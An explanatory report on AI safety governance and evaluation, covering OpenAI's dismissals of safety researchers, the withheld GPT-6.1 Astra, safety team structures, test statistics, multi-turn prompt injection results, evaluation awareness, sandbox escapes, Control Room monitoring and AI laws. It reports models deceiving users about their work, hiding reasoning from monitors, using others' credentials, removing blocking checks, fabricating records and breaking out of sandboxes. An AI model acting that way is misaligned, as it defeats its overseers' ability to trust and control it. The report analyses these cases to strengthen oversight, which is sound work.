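In posts quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He replied that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had implied that he leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI, reported in Scripps News's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers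 in dispute over AI risks*, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it with other companies.

OpenAI said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that an investigation found that all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what their letter described. The company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, which answers the researchers' fear that it would use the dismissals as an excuse to end such work.

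Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published what the researchers shared. The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts* reports the researchers' claim that nearly 400 employees signed a petition in July for an industry-wide slowdown. This slightly favours the company's account, because OpenAI would have dismissed far more than three people if open dissent were enough to get someone fired.

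The effect on other staff doesn't depend on who is right, though. An employee answering an investigator's questions now knows that a colleague lost his job over something he told METR, but not what it was, so she may say less. OpenAI had also dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024, and Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* notes that it was unclear then, too, what information was involved. A company legitimately needs to keep secrets. It could protect both the secrets and the reports by writing down in advance what safety staff may tell an outside investigator, and by having someone who doesn't answer to management review any decision to dismiss those staff.

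In November, Axios reported concerns at Anthropic as well as OpenAI, citing more than two dozen sources. According to IBTimes UK's summary, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, some unreleased models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Some insiders wanted new training to stop, and employees feared that their leaders would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it.

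Two dozen people are a tiny share of the two companies' staff, and anonymous sources are self-selected. Still, if even that many employees think a reporter is more likely to get results than their managers, it is a bad sign for how the companies handle concerns raised internally.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Mowshowitz, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to go ahead without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

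Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and keeping it from being lazy, or giving up when a task gets difficult. Astra was less lazy than earlier models, so OpenAI was forgoing a real improvement by holding it back.

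The researchers who raised the concern had several advantages that the testers of GPT-4o lacked. They had measurements and could compare them with those of the model's predecessor. The decision also came days after OpenAI had paused training because of another escape, when executives were probably more receptive than usual. And the delay did OpenAI fairly little harm, since GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month and the company hoped to use the same base model for further training.

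Sam Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. He may well be right, which limits what the case can prove. Customers dislike a model that lies about its work, so the decision served both safety and sales. By contrast, users had liked the flattering version of GPT-4o in the trial, and OpenAI released it. A harder test of the company's process would be a model that customers love but that endangers other people.

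### A separate team or shared responsibility

OpenAI has changed its safety teams several times. In 2023 it created the Superalignment team to work on controlling AI much smarter than people, and promised the team 20 per cent of its computing resources. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. The company said it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

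In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) argued that the company had either abandoned its concern about catastrophic risk or never been sincere about it. He did not discuss the company's own explanation, which is reasonable, since moving safety specialists into the teams that build models is roughly what integrated safety requires. But the specialists have to stay, and by August 2024 only about 16 of some 30 employees working on the safety of highly advanced AI remained, according to a former colleague quoted in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*.

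The same argument arose again two years later. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported on 11 July that OpenAI was merging safety with research under a new vice-president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them.

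OpenAI denied this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the team still exists and has leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all report to Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Both sides agree that different senior people now handle different subjects, so the dispute is largely about whether to call that arrangement a team. Constantin objects that no single team now considers all the risks together, though OpenAI could answer that Jain does.

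A separate safety team can be more independent because its members' bonuses need not depend on a launch. It can also compare risks across projects and develop more expertise than a product engineer with a few spare hours, and it is clearly responsible if it misses something. But executives can ignore the team, deny it resources or close it. OpenAI's Superalignment team depended on the company for computing power, and one of its leaders said it had struggled to get enough. A separate team also tends to learn about a model late, when it can only approve the model or oppose its release.

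Shared responsibility means somebody who cares about safety is present when engineers choose the training data and write the scoring rules. Safety work that is part of every engineer's job is hard for a company to abolish, but the company can let it fade unannounced as each engineer gives it slightly less time every month. Problems that cross subjects are also easy to miss. The Hugging Face incident involved hacking skill, flawed training, a leaky sandbox and absent monitoring, and a specialist in any one of these could reasonably have thought the danger lay in somebody else's area.

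The choice of structure therefore matters less than who can stop a test like the one that reached Hugging Face, whether that person's pay depends on the release date, and who can overrule them. An organisation chart may not show these facts, but an employee could ask about them after a reorganisation. If nobody can answer, the company has lost clear responsibility for stopping such a test, even if it calls the change integration or streamlining.

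### Three lines of defence

Banks and many other companies try to combine independence with shared responsibility by dividing risk management among three groups. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) proposed that AI companies do the same. At Linnet's maker, the arrangement might look like this.

| Line | Who | Main duty | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Engineers and product managers | Build Linnet safely and record its known faults | Head of product |
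| Second | Safety and risk specialists | Set rules, advise the first line and challenge its claims | Head of safety |
| Third | Internal auditors | Check whether the other two lines do what they claim | The board of directors |

In the earlier example, the engineer who saw Linnet invent its results belongs to the first line, so she has a duty to record the fault. The second line reads the record and can object to the launch. Months later, an auditor picks 20 recorded faults at random, finds out what happened to each, and tells the board that managers closed six of them without a reason. Most of the OpenAI cases lacked this last step. The auditor has no stake in the launch and can report the managers without their permission.

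The second line both helps the engineers and judges them, so it may go easy on work it helped to design. Each line may take less care because the other two exist. An auditor can confirm that a safety review took place but may not know enough about AI to tell whether it was any good. The three lines also divide up duties without giving anyone a veto, so a company has to decide separately who holds one.

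One option is to require several approvals. OpenAI's September proposal would require the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist to agree to frontier training runs. Mowshowitz would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that no single level of management holds all the power. His worry fits the three-lines scheme, since all of OpenAI's approvers belong to the first two lines. At a workshop held by Rakova and colleagues, several groups recommended veto powers at many levels, from individual employees to the board, and wanted a decision to stop to be final.

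Giving more people a veto makes it more likely that a safe launch will be blocked. If eight people each have a veto, and each independently blocks a safe launch 5 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34 per cent. A company that loses a third of its safe launches this way will soon start appointing people who never object. It would be wiser to give a few people a final veto and everybody else a temporary one.

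*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes how a temporary veto could work. Many employers in construction and manufacturing have a Stop Work Authority, which lets any worker halt a job that looks dangerous without fear of punishment. The most cautious version for AI would let any member of staff pause a training run immediately. The concern would then go up the chain of command, and the board would decide whether to resume if nobody lower down resolved it. Work would stay paused in the meantime, so delay would no longer favour the people who want to continue, and they would have to justify resuming. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts shifts the burden of proof in the same way.

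Someone also has to check that these powers are real. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish who owns each important decision, when the arrangement began, and whether anyone has ever used or tested the power to stop. Companies would record any challenge before the decision is made, and would publish the name of anyone who overrides a warning but withhold the challenger's name from the public. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number of decisions changed after a challenge the most informative figure, since a company where people listen may rarely need a veto. They recognise that naming people can backfire, as when a surgeon protects his record by refusing very sick patients, so they would judge a decision by what its owner knew at the time, not by how it turned out.

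Even the board's authority can fail. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because its members believed he had misled them. Transformer reports that 95 per cent of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign. Altman returned, and the directors most concerned about safety lost their seats. Although the dispute was not about a particular launch, it suggests that a board may be unable to protect an auditor or head of safety who relies on it.

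## The difficulty of measuring whether a system is safe

A head of safety with a secure veto would still have to decide when to use it. A bridge inspector has an easier job. The designer calculates the load that the bridge must carry, and engineers can drive loaded lorries onto it and compare how far it sags with the sag predicted by calculation. A successful test at 40 tonnes also shows that the bridge can hold lighter loads, such as 30 tonnes.

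An AI model has no equivalent of a load limit, below which it is known to be safe. People use Linnet in ways its maker never specified, and passing a hard test does not guarantee that it will pass an easier one. For example, it may refuse a blunt request for malware but agree to a polite one. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* concedes that a company cannot put a model in every possible environment and has to rely on proxies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the science of measuring AI safety "relatively immature" in its *Issue Brief* on safety evaluations.

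The difficulty of measuring safety makes safety work hard to schedule. A manager can put "inspect the bolts" in a project plan because the inspector can say when she has finished. "Make sure the system is safe" has no obvious end, so the work may stop only because the launch date has arrived.

Written thresholds help less than one might expect. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reviews Anthropic's decision that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's higher threshold for biological weapons, though its scores had risen modestly. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know what score would have changed it.

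A numerical threshold is of limited use if the measurement is too rough to show which side of it a model is on. Another of Anthropic's thresholds is whether AI doubles the pace of the company's AI research. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 fell short, but Mowshowitz objected that the estimated speed-up of 1.88 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, could not rule out a doubling. The day after the release, Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold had been met, because of what it expected from future models.

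### What 3,000 clean tests can show

Suppose Linnet's testers are looking for one dangerous act, such as deleting a clinic's records without permission, and they don't see it in 3,000 tests. If Linnet does this with probability *p* in each test, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^3000. The testers can find the value of *p* that would make a clean record as unlikely as 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^3000 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

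Seeing no deletions in these tests gives 95 per cent confidence that the deletion rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If the rate were higher, the chance of seeing none would have been less than 5 per cent. The true rate may be zero, but it may also be just under that limit, in which case a million uses would produce nearly 1,000 deletions.

To bring the limit down to 1 in a million, the testers would need about 3 million clean tests. This might be feasible for short questions. But if each test is a day of work by an agent, the tests would take more than 8,000 years of running time. The company could spread them over many machines, but it would still have to pay for them and check the results, and it would probably have replaced the model before it finished.

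Even the limit of 1 in 1,000 depends on several assumptions.

- The tests are independent. If the testers wrote 100 versions of each of 30 situations, they may have learned little more than 30 tests would tell them, and 30 clean tests only put the rate below about 1 in 10.
- The tests resemble real use. A rate measured on tidy databases may not apply to a clinic with duplicate records and a half-finished backup.
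- The grader notices every deletion. If it misses one in five, the limit rises to about 1 in 800.
- Nobody has tuned Linnet to these tests. If engineers fix a deletion and rerun the same 3,000 tests, a clean result mostly shows that the fix works on those tests.
- Linnet behaves the same way when it is being tested as when it is working.

A company can also search for failures instead of sampling at random. OpenAI gives auditor agents a lot of computing power to modify tasks, watch how a model responds and adapt their next attempt. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records to replace lost data without telling the user. Such a search can find a rare failure far sooner than random tests would, but it gives little information about how often the failure happens in ordinary use, because the auditor works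 hard to provoke it. Monitoring real work gives a better estimate, although OpenAI notes that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect, and by then people are already exposed to them.

### Single prompts and refusal rates

In *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, Anthropic set out what it had learned about designing these tests and warned that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Much of its criticism concerns the common habits of judging a model by its answer to a single prompt and counting refusals as successes.

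A model that refuses every question about suicide would score perfectly on a test that counts refusals, but it would also turn away a person in crisis who needed to know where to get help. Anthropic wants tests to count both harmful answers and needless refusals as failures. For requests about biology or hacking, it expects a good answer to help with the legitimate part and leave out the operational details, according to Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

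Tests that use single prompts miss harm that builds up over a conversation. Business Standard describes an example from the paper in which a user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but together they reveal a plan for a romance scam. Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate.

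A longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail, so two failure rates are comparable only if the conversations were about equally long. Companies increasingly use AI models to grade test transcripts because there are too many for people to read. These graders can overlook harmful information, or favour long answers or models from their own company. For example, a grader might pass an answer because it contains a warning, even though dangerous instructions follow. Anthropic therefore advises checking AI graders against human experts.

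The paper offers recommendations rather than new experimental evidence, and the company that wrote it sells the models it tests. But a company gains little by telling customers that its scores may mislead them, so the admission is fairly credible. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) had already described many existing test suites as limited indicators of safety.

Cisco, which sells security products, measured how much single-prompt tests can miss. Its researchers tried to get 15 commercial models to misbehave, using 30,090 single prompts and 1,456 longer conversations. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports the results below.

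| Model | Attacks that succeeded with a single prompt | Attacks that succeeded over a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

A buyer who saw only the first column would rank GPT-5.4 ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 and put Nova Micro last. In the second column, Claude Opus 4.6 ranks ahead of GPT-5.4, and Nova Micro ranks well ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. Settings also affect the results, since switching on Grok's reasoning cut its second-column figure to 43.5 per cent. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the researchers found no public benchmark or model documentation that showed this kind of variation.

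Part of the increase may come from repetition rather than clever escalation. The conversations averaged nearly five prompts, and five independent attempts, each with a 3.6 per cent chance of success, would produce at least one success about 17 per cent of the time, close to the figure for Claude. The same calculation gives about 13 per cent for GPT-5.4, roughly half of what Cisco found. The comparison is rough because the two sets of prompts may differ in other ways. Cisco also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that customers need protection outside the model, because it sells such protection. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the table.

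Newer test results can still conflict. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company's account of its tests of the model, reports that it gave slightly fewer harmless answers to single prompts than Claude Opus 5 did. Over longer conversations, it did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. Whether Opus 5.5 is safer than Opus 5 therefore depends partly on which of these harms worries the reader most.

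### Models that recognise a test

A model may recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines recent figures on this from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through simulated situations designed to bring out bad behaviour. An investigator with interpretability tools then checked what the model wrote in each transcript, and its internal activity, for signs that it was treating the situation as a test. An AI judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the model's recognition of the test was connected to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

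These are shares of audit transcripts, so the 43 per cent figure doesn't measure how often Mythos 5.2 suspects a test in its ordinary work. cheema complains that the system card doesn't estimate how much recognising a test improved or worsened the model's behaviour, so readers cannot tell how far to discount the other results.

Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most of the tasks were impossible without escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A sceptic could suspect that the rate fell because the newer model had learned to recognise the test.

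Recognition alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. Opus 5.5 left the sandbox in only 3.3 per cent of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 left about six times as often, yet their recognition scores were almost the same. However, those scores come from a different set of tests, and Opus 5.5 might have been unusually good at recognising the sandbox tests.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look better than it is. OpenAI studied models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about what a test checks for) and was surprised to find that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the scores were useful for comparing models even though they misstated the rate of misbehaviour.

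Anthropic's August risk report says that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers can detect. Kumari explains in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that this matters for tests of dangerous abilities too, because a model might deliberately do badly on them. The usual remedy is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and asks a new model to continue them, but it finds that the simulated parts can still reveal that it is a test. A test that fooled one model may not fool the next, so developers have to keep making tests more realistic.

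### Scores that become targets

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to get worse once people aim at it. If Linnet's launch depends on a test score, engineers can raise the score by training Linnet on questions similar to those in the test, without making it any safer for patients. Test questions can also end up in the training data by accident and raise the score.

A safety score can also rise just because a model has become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found that many safety benchmarks (standard tests used to compare models) largely track general capability. They first collected the results of 26 chat models on ordinary benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of these results on which the models differed most. This combination accounted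 for about 71 per cent of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capability score.

They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on each safety benchmark. This correlation compares two rankings, so 100 per cent means the models come in the same order on both, and −100 per cent means the order is exactly reversed. They scored every safety benchmark so that a higher number meant a safer model.

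| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Avoiding discrimination in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
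| Not echoing a user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability or to the computing power used in training. A company could therefore train a larger model, report higher scores on those benchmarks and present this as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing.

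The Brier score shows how this can happen. People use it to check whether a model is suitably confident in its answers. Suppose one model has 60 per cent confidence in its answers, another has 90 per cent, and each is right exactly that often. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score adds a term for remaining uncertainty, which is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the second. Since a lower score is better, the second model looks better calibrated when it is only more accurate. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error without that extra term had a correlation of only 20.1 per cent.

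A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. If a more capable Linnet repeats fewer medical myths, patients benefit, whatever the reason. The correlation undermines only the claim that the company's safety work caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't guarantee a good benchmark. The negative correlation for weapons knowledge is unsurprising, since that benchmark tests knowledge and inverts the score.

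The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations may have changed, because developers can train directly against faults such as sycophancy. Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking benchmarks as training methods change. Cisco's researchers later used "safetywashing" to mean relying on single-prompt scores, which is a different mistake from measuring capability when trying to measure safety.

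### Box-ticking and false confidence

If a regulator or an executive requires a check, somebody has to record that it took place, and over time the record can become the goal. Linnet's maker might require a 99 per cent refusal rate on a list of harmful requests. Engineers train Linnet until it passes, and executives who see the pass on the launch form take it to mean that Linnet is safe. The person who wrote the list knows that it contains only single prompts in English, but the form has no space to record this limitation.

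Even an outside review can involve less scrutiny than its name suggests. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They relied entirely on the company's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They disclosed all this and expected future reviews to have different terms, but a form that records only whether an outsider has reviewed the report would omit these details.

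*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a LessWrong post, argues that companies publish the results of tests for dangerous abilities but usually don't explain why those results, which often look strong, mean that a model is safe. *Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes that developers state the assumptions behind their tests and defend them. For the 3,000 clean tests, the assumptions would take up half a page, and a reader could quickly see which were doubtful.

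Incidents can show that earlier confidence was too high. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to recent disclosures that some models had broken into real companies' systems during hacking tests.

A poor check can do harm if people rely on it too much. Suppose engineers who read Linnet's transcripts catch half of its dangerous faults, and the company then adds a required test that catches 40 per cent. If the engineers keep reading and the two methods miss faults independently, only 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 per cent of the faults get through. If the engineers stop reading because Linnet has passed the test, 60 per cent get through, compared with 50 per cent before the test was introduced.

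Defenders of required checks can reply that imperfect checks have saved lives in other fields, such as pilots' checklists and perhaps the US Navy's checks on its submarines' hulls. Some crews recite their checklists without looking, but nobody would abolish the checklists for that reason. The Linnet example also supports this reply, provided that the engineers keep reading the transcripts.

But many of those checks concern things an inspector can see, such as whether a valve is shut, and a hull does not behave differently during an inspection. The comparison therefore works best for an AI company's own precautions. Staff can check whether monitoring is running, whether a sandbox can reach the internet, and whether each test task is possible. These checks have a definite end, and even someone who is only ticking boxes can do them. Before the Hugging Face break-in, such a check would have found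 that monitoring was not connected to the test.

A checkbox can't capture whether Linnet is aligned, but a company can at least decide before testing how many tests it will run, what they must cover and which result would stop the launch. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends reading a safety evaluation like any other experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. For Linnet, the answer might be that it deleted no records in 3,000 simulated tasks, which supports launching it in one clinic with a backup but not in 500 clinics without one.

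## Reviews, safety cases, standards and laws that could make the practice routine

When a company decides before a test which result would stop a launch, it sets a rule for that test. A rule for a whole company or industry has to specify what triggers a check, who decides, what evidence they need, and what happens to a model that fails.

### OpenAI's stage reviews

Under the scheme that OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before it moves to external deployment. A change in who can use the model and what it can reach therefore triggers a review.

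During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation. IT之家 reports that the environments for training frontier models no longer connect to the live internet, and that restricted sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers separate them from other systems. In internal deployment, where staff can give the model wider access, the company depends more on the model's alignment, safeguards in the surrounding systems and live monitoring. Before internal deployment, reviewers therefore have to assess the model's behavior, because evidence that it never escaped its sandbox is of little use once employees can run it outside one.

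A jump in capability can also trigger stronger safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for hacking. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI wrote much of the framework defining these levels back in 2023. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company said in August that it was rewriting the framework and adding safeguards earlier in development.

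If a model lacks the evidence, its developer has to delay it. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it did smaller training runs to check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment, Help Net Security reports. Discarding a small run wastes little compute, but small runs may miss faults that appear only at full scale.

OpenAI can also stop individual jobs, through a system called Control Room. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* describes how it works.

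1. Every research job gets its own identifier. If a model acts as an agent in the job, somebody must first have approved a safety justification for it.
2. Before the model produces any output, the software that runs it asks Control Room for permission.
3. A second model watches the training of every frontier model and can tell Control Room to stop the job.
4. Control Room then refuses that job's requests. Output ends within 35 seconds, with the delay arising because the software briefly stores earlier permissions.
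5. If Control Room itself fails or comes under attack, no model can produce output until it is working again. This rule started with frontier research, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest.

The last step improves on the July 2026 arrangements, under which agents could carry on unmonitored. Thirty-five seconds is also very short compared with the days the Hugging Face break-in lasted. But a fast switch helps only if somebody or something triggers it, and in June the staff on call chose not to stop the test. OpenAI, which wants the model finished, also decides for itself whether a justification is good enough.

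### Safety cases for reinforcement learning

OpenAI's September proposal has a different trigger. The company would need safety documentation and the approval of three senior people before continuing a frontier RL run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists many of the guidelines' provisions.

- Agents and people check the training tasks for flaws, and graders penalise attempts to exploit them.
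- Developers track how often the model recognises a test and set a level that blocks further progress.
- Automated graders do not see the model's chain of thought.
- Partly trained copies of the model attack the sandbox and every service that the model could touch, so that engineers can close the gaps they find.
- The company keeps transcripts in storage that nobody can alter afterwards.
- A live monitor catches as many bad actions as possible, and the most urgent alerts call a person and pause the run automatically.

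Several of these measures would have been useful in July, especially the testing of shared services and the tamper-proof transcripts. Using a model to attack its own sandbox is sensible because it may find gaps that engineers would miss, but this also gives the model practice at escaping. OpenAI wants a safety analysis before each exercise of this kind.

The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment, so a company could follow all of them without having a full safety case. OpenAI also doubts that it can yet make safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

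### Arguing from tests and arguing from decisions

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) ask whether AI researchers have understood safety cases, the method they are borrowing. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. In such industries, engineers begin the safety case when development starts and update it until they retire the system.

Work on AI safety cases has mostly focused on the decision to release a finished model. Developers argue that the model is safe to deploy because their tests found no serious problem. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aerospace, where a system is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development. Aerospace engineers test for bird strikes, but that test is one step in a much longer argument for safety. Feakins and colleagues think no other safety-critical industry would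 accept a safety case that ignored the earlier decisions.

Suppose Linnet's maker wants to argue that Linnet will not destroy a clinic's records. A safety case based only on tests might cite 3,000 simulated tasks without a deletion. A case that covers development would add evidence that engineers removed training tasks that rewarded deleting files, that the product cannot delete a record without a person's approval, and that the clinic keeps a backup. If the 3,000 tasks turn out to be very similar, the first case fails, but the second still has evidence of three other safeguards.

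Feakins and colleagues describe the risk management that should come before the argument. Developers identify the hazards, eliminate those they can, make the others less likely or less severe, and record what they did. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. Under the British regulatory principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", the owner can stop when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

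This principle is difficult to apply to catastrophes. If a disaster could permanently disempower humanity, even a negligible probability of it might seem to justify unlimited spending. Feakins and colleagues recognise this problem and offer the principle as a way to avoid it, but someone still has to judge which costs are disproportionate.

In their example about weapons knowledge, Feakins and colleagues give up on early prevention too quickly. They start by claiming that developers cannot completely remove such knowledge because pre-training uses so much text, and then turn to post-training safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues' experiments suggest that filtering that text can keep much of this knowledge out with little extra compute, at least in small models. Feakins and colleagues do mention changing pre-training elsewhere, and a safety case that follows their method should record whether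 the developer tried it.

A safety case that covers the whole of development can still become a formality, which safety engineers call "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues discuss a critic, Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that building a proper safety case involves collecting evidence throughout development. That is a good answer for a company that starts with the hazards, but an employee with a deadline to deliver a convincing case will probably look for evidence in its favour.

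OpenAI's September guidelines partly address the criticism, because they document decisions made while the model is still learning. Feakins and colleagues also point out that separate cases for separate phases can miss how one phase affects the next, and the guidelines show this problem too. If Linnet learns to satisfy graders during RL, the case for its internal deployment needs to mention this.

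### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

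The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including at points during development that they choose. The code lists filtering the training data as a possible safeguard. Signatories may continue to develop, use or sell the model only if they judge the risks acceptable, and they explain that judgement in a report to the EU's AI Office around the time of release. The Commission can still demand information, order changes, or restrict or recall the model. It can also fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

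California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure and does not require official approval before a model is released. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. The law protects certain employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

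The law defines a critical incident narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Deceiving the developer counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Nobody was injured when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the break-in happened during a test, so it isn't clear that the law would have required a report.

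New York's RAISE Act broadly follows the Californian model but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315.

### The White House accord

The accord is voluntary. Government officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December 2026 to set dates for carrying it out, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will introduce controls to stop models from getting into other systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards and "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

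These steps would give some companies an auditor and a board committee they might not otherwise have. But each company chooses its own auditor and wouldn't break any law by missing a deadline.

| Instrument | Status | Training | Internal use | Release and operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's November scheme | Company policy | Isolation and monitoring | Safety review, then close monitoring | Safety review, then defences against misuse and misalignment |
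| OpenAI's September guidelines | Company proposal | RL only | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Law with a voluntary code | Risk assessment at points the company chooses | Partly covered, through the code's decision on acceptable risk | Report around release, then incident reports |
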